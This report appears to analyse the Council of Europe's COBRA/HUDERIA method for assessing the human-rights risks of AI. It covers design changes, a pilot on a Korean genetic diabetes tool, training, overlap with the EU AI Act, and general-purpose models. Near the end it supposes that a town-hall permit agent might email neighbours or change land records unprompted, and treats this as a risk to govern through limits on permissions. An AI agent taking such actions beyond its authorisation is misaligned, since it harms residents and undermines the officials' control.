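| Questions | 106, with an automatic report | 34 open questions and two reference tables |
| Risk factors | Moderate, major or prohibitive | Listed by context, with no grades |
| Legal basis and prohibited systems | "STOP" messages | No stop questions; the team considers incompatibility during triage |
| Severity at the first stage | Gravity and number of people | Scale, scope and reversibility |
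| Combining the ratings | Fixed sum of severity and likelihood | Authorities or project teams choose a method |
| Leaving the process | Not possible, even with a low score | Possible after triage |

Counting reversibility from the start is a clear improvement. In the employment case, the likely length of an appeal matters as much as the number of applicants, and a team can find out that length before it consults anyone. COBRA also partly addresses Mantelero's objection to absolute numbers, because scope includes vulnerability and the team considers in the later impact assessment what proportion of a group the system harms.

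The way out after triage lets the office with its meeting-room software answer the questions and stop.

Dropping the question on legal basis is harder to defend. A public authority that acts without legal authority breaches the rule of law even when the risk of harm is low. The early Council of Europe draft that Statewatch put online still listed the need to establish a system's lawfulness as a risk factor. In list A, the team now considers how heavily the law regulates the sector and which obligations apply, and other questions cover the legal basis for using personal data, but none requires the team to establish that the system as a whole is lawful. A question about each country's own law would have worked anywhere, unlike a list of prohibited systems taken from EU law, which would not have suited Canada or Japan.

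COBRA also lost the distinction between circumstantial and modifiable risk factors. The Statewatch draft kept it because a team should correct its own poor practices but can only prepare for dangers that come from outside. Sorting factors by context does not show which ones to correct and which to prepare for. List B, for example, includes both poor training data, which the team can replace, and determined hackers, whom it can only prepare for.

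### Who chooses the method

The Statewatch draft is undated, but it treats the methodology as an annex to the future treaty, so it probably predates the January 2023 decision to make the methodology a separate, non-binding text. The draft already uses the name COBRA and includes a mechanism for combining scale, scope and likelihood. States could work out the details, but could not decide the basic meaning of "significant levels of risk". A system could reach that level if people used its output in a listed sector to inform laws, or to inform or make decisions affecting rights.

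At the January 2023 session, Leslie and the CAI's secretariat argued that the method should leave national authorities a "margin of appreciation", a term from European human rights law for a state's room to decide. They argued that national authorities know their country's legal, political and social conditions best, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a business observer's report, notes that several delegations also wanted care taken over how the various risk frameworks would interact.

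In September 2024 the CAI was still asking for a better description of how the mechanism for grading risks worked, and for a way to reconcile it with a threshold approach, in which only systems above a certain level need attention. The text adopted two months later mentions thresholds as one option among several and leaves the choice of method to "the authorities or, where applicable, the AI project teams". The Council of Europe's minutes give the committee's comments collectively, so they do not show which states wanted this freedom or whether anyone opposed it.

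There are good reasons not to fix a score. A government that already has a working impact assessment can add COBRA's questions on rights without running two scoring systems. A country whose law sorts systems into risk classes can keep those classes. The PCRA's weights were also arbitrary enough that requiring them would have imposed their faults on every state.

The drawback of having no fixed score is that two teams could agree on every rating in the table for the employment classifier and still triage it differently. One might use a rule that any critical harm leads to a full assessment, while the other might average the six impacts and find the result acceptable. Both would have followed COBRA correctly, and their different conclusions would reflect their methods more than the classifier.

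Self-assessment makes this worse. The team that wants the system may also rate it, choose how to combine the ratings and decide whether to stop, and it could choose the method after seeing the ratings. The team also estimated its own risks in the 2021 version, so the fixed formula did not prevent wishful thinking. But an outsider could at least see which estimate had kept the score low, and the team had to assume the worst when judging gravity, a rule that COBRA does not contain.

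The order of the stages adds to the difficulty. HUDERIA has an exercise in which team members reflect on how their background and position may limit what they see. This exercise is part of stakeholder engagement, which comes after triage, so a team that stops early never does it. Consultation could correct an overconfident rating, but it also comes too late and is optional.

Governments can fix most of these problems without giving up flexibility between countries. Because the Methodology allows "the authorities" to choose, a ministry could prescribe one method for all its agencies, require a full assessment for any critical harm, and have someone outside the project review each decision to stop. This freedom is useful to states but much riskier when individual teams exercise it. More guidance may follow, as the Council of Europe has instructed the CDNET to complete a further document on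 COBRA and stakeholder engagement by 31 December 2026. The draft that the CDNET discussed in April dealt with engagement, and the minutes of that meeting do not mention a method for combining ratings.

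## Use so far and the fit with EU law

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April, describes in detail a trial of COBRA on a South Korean medical tool that is still too immature for use with patients.

### The diabetes pilot

The tool, XPRS, comes from Seoul National University and is meant to help doctors understand polygenic risk scores. Such a score adds up the small effects of hundreds or thousands of genetic variants to estimate someone's inherited risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes. XPRS calculates how much each gene and variant contributed to the score and shows the results as charts. Its developers trained and validated it on Korean and Japanese data. They intend the scores mainly for screening whole populations, though a doctor could also use them to recommend frequent glucose tests or early medication.

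The sixteen authors include specialists in law, ethics, medicine and computer science. Some were insiders. Two of the five members of the medical group had developed XPRS, and the human rights group included an official who works for the Council of Europe committee behind HUDERIA.

The team combined COBRA with Z-Inspection, an ethics review in which people from different fields discuss realistic scenarios for using a system. They describe the problems in their own words, then match them to the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Separate groups dealt with technology, with healthcare, and with ethics, law and human rights.

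Only the last group, of seven members, used COBRA. It began with open discussions and then had ChatGPT answer the COBRA questions, which the Council of Europe had not yet published. Some members compared these draft answers with the earlier discussions and picked out the most relevant points, and the whole group checked the selection.

| Subject | COBRA findings, after the group's revision | Z-Inspection discussions |
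|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Less reliable predictions for people who are not Korean or Japanese, with a danger of misdiagnosis | The same concern, and a need to warn doctors when a patient differs from the training population |
| Genetic data | A high risk that insurers or employers would use the scores | Who may see, sell or keep the data, and whether the tool needs so much of it |
| Effect on patients | Distress or unnecessary treatment after an alarming or mistaken score | The right not to know, when to tell a patient, and doctors relying too heavily on the score |
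| Children | Early estimates may not hold as a child grows, and may change how the child sees itself | Absent from the list of ethical issues |
| Benefits | Better health, and fairer access to the results of science | No clear medical decision that the score would support |

The group was short of time and experts and wanted to get to know the questions quickly, so it turned to ChatGPT for a draft. The draft was detailed and well organised, and it raised points that the earlier discussions had missed. It also contained errors and generalities, so the group had to revise it heavily. Revising it was awkward because nobody in the group could explain the answers or felt ownership of them. Beuthan and colleagues concluded that the draft was not a final assessment and that a balanced one would take considerably more human work.

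If a group of specialists was tempted to have a chatbot answer 34 open questions, the IT office of a small town will be too, and it is less likely to notice the mistakes. A questionnaire is useful partly because the team has to think about its own system to answer it, and a team that only edits a chatbot's plausible draft does less of that thinking.

The pilot is reasonable evidence that experts can apply the lists to a real system outside Europe and find subjects worth discussing. It provides little evidence, if any, about whether the screening works, because the published human rights findings include no ratings of scale, scope, reversibility or probability, and no triage decision. The group used COBRA to map risks, not to decide how much further assessment XPRS needed.

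That decision would have been easy anyway, since a genetic test that could affect millions of people obviously needs a full assessment. Because the open discussions came first, the pilot also cannot show what the group would have found with COBRA alone. A proper trial would include harmless and borderline systems, with several teams rating each one separately and a later check on whether the systems they cleared did any harm.

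### Other uses and training

Other evidence of use is thin. The Council of Europe (2024) mentioned a piloting programme in slides from July 2024, but published results from it are hard to find. At CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, several organisations seeking observer status mentioned HUDERIA as a model they use, implement or take inspiration from. The Council of Europe minutes do not name them or describe any results. Delegates from South Korea and Egypt stressed the importance of aligning national approaches with models such as HUDERIA, which shows intent but not yet national use.

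Training has advanced further. In *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), the Council of Europe announced two programmes, launched in Strasbourg in June 2025. The first session of the HUDERIA Academy, a course, brought together about 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives over three days. In the HUDERIA Platform, a forum, 20 to 25 technical experts were to comment on how practical the method is for people who build and use AI systems.

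The Academy has since moved on to particular fields:

- **Health, 21–23 September 2026:** 30 policy makers, health professionals and others met in Paris. The Council of Europe organised the session with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute supported it.
- **Local government, 17–19 November 2026:** teams from 20 local and regional authorities in 18 countries met in Paris. The plan in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* was for them to test the method on a local use of AI and draw lessons for adapting it. According to the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities' *Newsroom*, they learned to assess risks and called for continued support.

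The local session is the more useful of the two for judging COBRA, because municipal staff are closer to its intended users than the Korean specialists were. A published record of where the municipal staff got stuck or disagreed would be more informative than attendance figures.

The Platform met again on 12–13 February 2026 to discuss whether the COBRA lists were usable and how they fitted with other tools, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*. The experts also discussed an online version and the needs of private companies. The CAI had already adopted the lists, so the comments were more likely to influence future materials than the lists themselves. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what, and the public summary does not report the criticisms.

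More evidence may come from an online collection of HUDERIA cases, which CDNET must set up with the OECD by 30 June 2027. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) give "successful use cases" in the public sector as an example of what to collect. Success stories would help other teams learn the method but would be little help in judging how reliable it is. The most useful cases would be ones where a team stopped after triage and the system later caused harm, or where two teams reached opposite decisions.

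### The supporting materials

At its meeting of 21–23 October 2026, CDNET adopted the documents on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities that were due that year, according to the Council of Europe. The announcement mentions no new guidance on COBRA, so teams may still lack help combining their ratings. If the Committee of Ministers takes as long over the new documents as it did over the COBRA lists, it will approve them in February 2027.

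Guidelines on buying AI systems, a report on how HUDERIA fits with other frameworks, and templates for the paperwork are due by the end of 2027. The buying guidelines could matter most to public bodies, which often buy software and can demand information from a supplier only during negotiations.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act overlaps with COBRA. It requires certain "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty does not apply to "providers", which develop a system or put it on the market.

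| | COBRA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any public or private team, voluntarily unless a government requires it | Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
| Which systems | Any AI system | High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure |
| When | From the planning stage, with later reviews | Before first use, with updates if the details change |
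| Can the team stop early? | Yes, after triage | No |
| Who receives the result | Nobody, unless national rules say otherwise | The national market surveillance authority |

The duty does not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, but in 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027. HUDERIA's templates are due four weeks after the new date, which is too late for deployers that want to use them for their first assessments.

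The regional employment agency with the ranking classifier would have to do the assessment, because it is a public body and Annex III includes recruitment. A private recruitment firm could use the same classifier for private clients without doing one. COBRA does not distinguish between the two, since applicants can suffer the same discrimination in both cases.

The diabetes tool is harder to classify. Beuthan and colleagues thought that it would fall under point 5(b) of Annex III if it influenced medical recommendations. That looks like a mistake, because point 5(b) covers credit scoring. A diagnostic tool would more likely be high-risk as a medical device, and Article 27 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. A hospital might therefore owe no fundamental rights assessment for XPRS, and COBRA could fill that gap. An insurer that used the scores to set health premiums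 would owe an assessment.

Where Article 27 does apply, a COBRA analysis could supply a good part of the content. The deployer must cover six subjects:

- **How it will use the system:** COBRA's scoping step provides most of this.
- **For how long and how often:** the COBRA ratings cover the duration of harm, but the deployer would have to add the planned period and frequency of use.
- **Who is likely to be affected:** scoping and the scope rating cover this well.
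- **The specific risks of harm to those people:** this is the purpose of COBRA's mapping step, although the deployer must also take account of information from the provider.
- **Human oversight:** list C raises the right questions, but the deployer must describe the actual arrangements and follow the provider's instructions.
- **What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints:** COBRA does not cover this, and the deployer would need HUDERIA's mitigation plan or something similar.

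The Act instructs the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template, which the deployer must complete and submit, so a COBRA report alone would not be enough. In similar cases, the Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, so a software company could run COBRA once and pass the results to its customers. Each customer would still have to check whether its own setting was similar enough. If the deployer has already done a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law, the new assessment adds to it.

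COBRA's triage step could conflict with Article 27 of the EU AI Act. A public body might decide under COBRA that the harms were unlikely and stop, but Article 27 would still require the full assessment. EU public bodies should therefore check first whether Article 27 covers them, and use triage only to decide how much to do beyond the legal minimum.

COBRA's order of work would not prevent its use in a fundamental rights impact assessment. Like COBRA, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which advises EU-funded researchers, puts planning, scoping and risk identification before risk analysis and management. It also has a section on combining the assessment with an ethics review, as the Korean team did with COBRA. The advice is not official EU guidance, so following it would not guarantee that an authority accepts the result.

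### General-purpose models and agents

COBRA relies on knowing an AI system's purpose and setting. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no single purpose because customers can use them for many tasks. An AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision, may have a clear goal but chooses its own way of reaching it.

COBRA questions B.6.2 (systems that are hard to explain or predict), B.6.7 (repurposing) and C.5.1 (autonomy) are especially relevant. How much they would help can only be inferred, because the Korean pilot dealt with a tool that has one main purpose and takes no actions of its own. In April 2026, when CDNET's members discussed a study of AI trends due by June 2027, they named AI companions and autonomous tools among their areas of interest.

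The question on repurposing was useful for the diabetes score because the group could name the likely misuses. It would be less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model, who would have to answer "yes" whether or not the model was dangerous. Mapping would also be difficult, because all 35 domains in table F could be relevant, and the developer could not estimate how likely a harm was, or how many people it would affect, without knowing what each customer planned to do. For example, OpenAI could not realistically have listed drafting a human rights assessment of a genetic test among ChatGPT's intended uses.

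COBRA should work better for the customer, such as a hospital that builds a patient chatbot on such a model. The hospital knows its sector, patients and staff, so it can answer most of lists A and C. It would struggle with list B's questions about training data, bias and testing, because only the developer has that information. The two would have to divide the work, so CDNET's new document on roles and responsibilities matters more here than for a tool that one organisation both builds and uses.

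EU law divides the duties in a similar way. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate those models for large-scale risks, regardless of how customers use them. COBRA has no separate list for assessing a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

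With AI agents, even the customer may know too little about what the system will do. Suppose a town hall uses an agent to process building permits. The town hall's team can describe the sector, the law and the applicants, but the agent might email a neighbour, change a land record or reject an incomplete form. The team cannot list all the possible actions in advance or say how likely they are. Questions B.6.2 and C.5.1 would correctly lead the team to record two risk factors, but would not help it rate the harms.

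The team could avoid part of this problem by analysing the agent's permissions (which records it can change, whom it can contact, and which actions need a person's approval) instead of its expected behaviour. Reversibility would then be the most useful of COBRA's four ratings, because the team doesn't need to know how often the agent will take an action to judge whether the town could undo it. The town could let the agent draft rejections but require an official to send them. The team would have to repeat the analysis whenever the agent was given a new tool or its underlying model was replaced.
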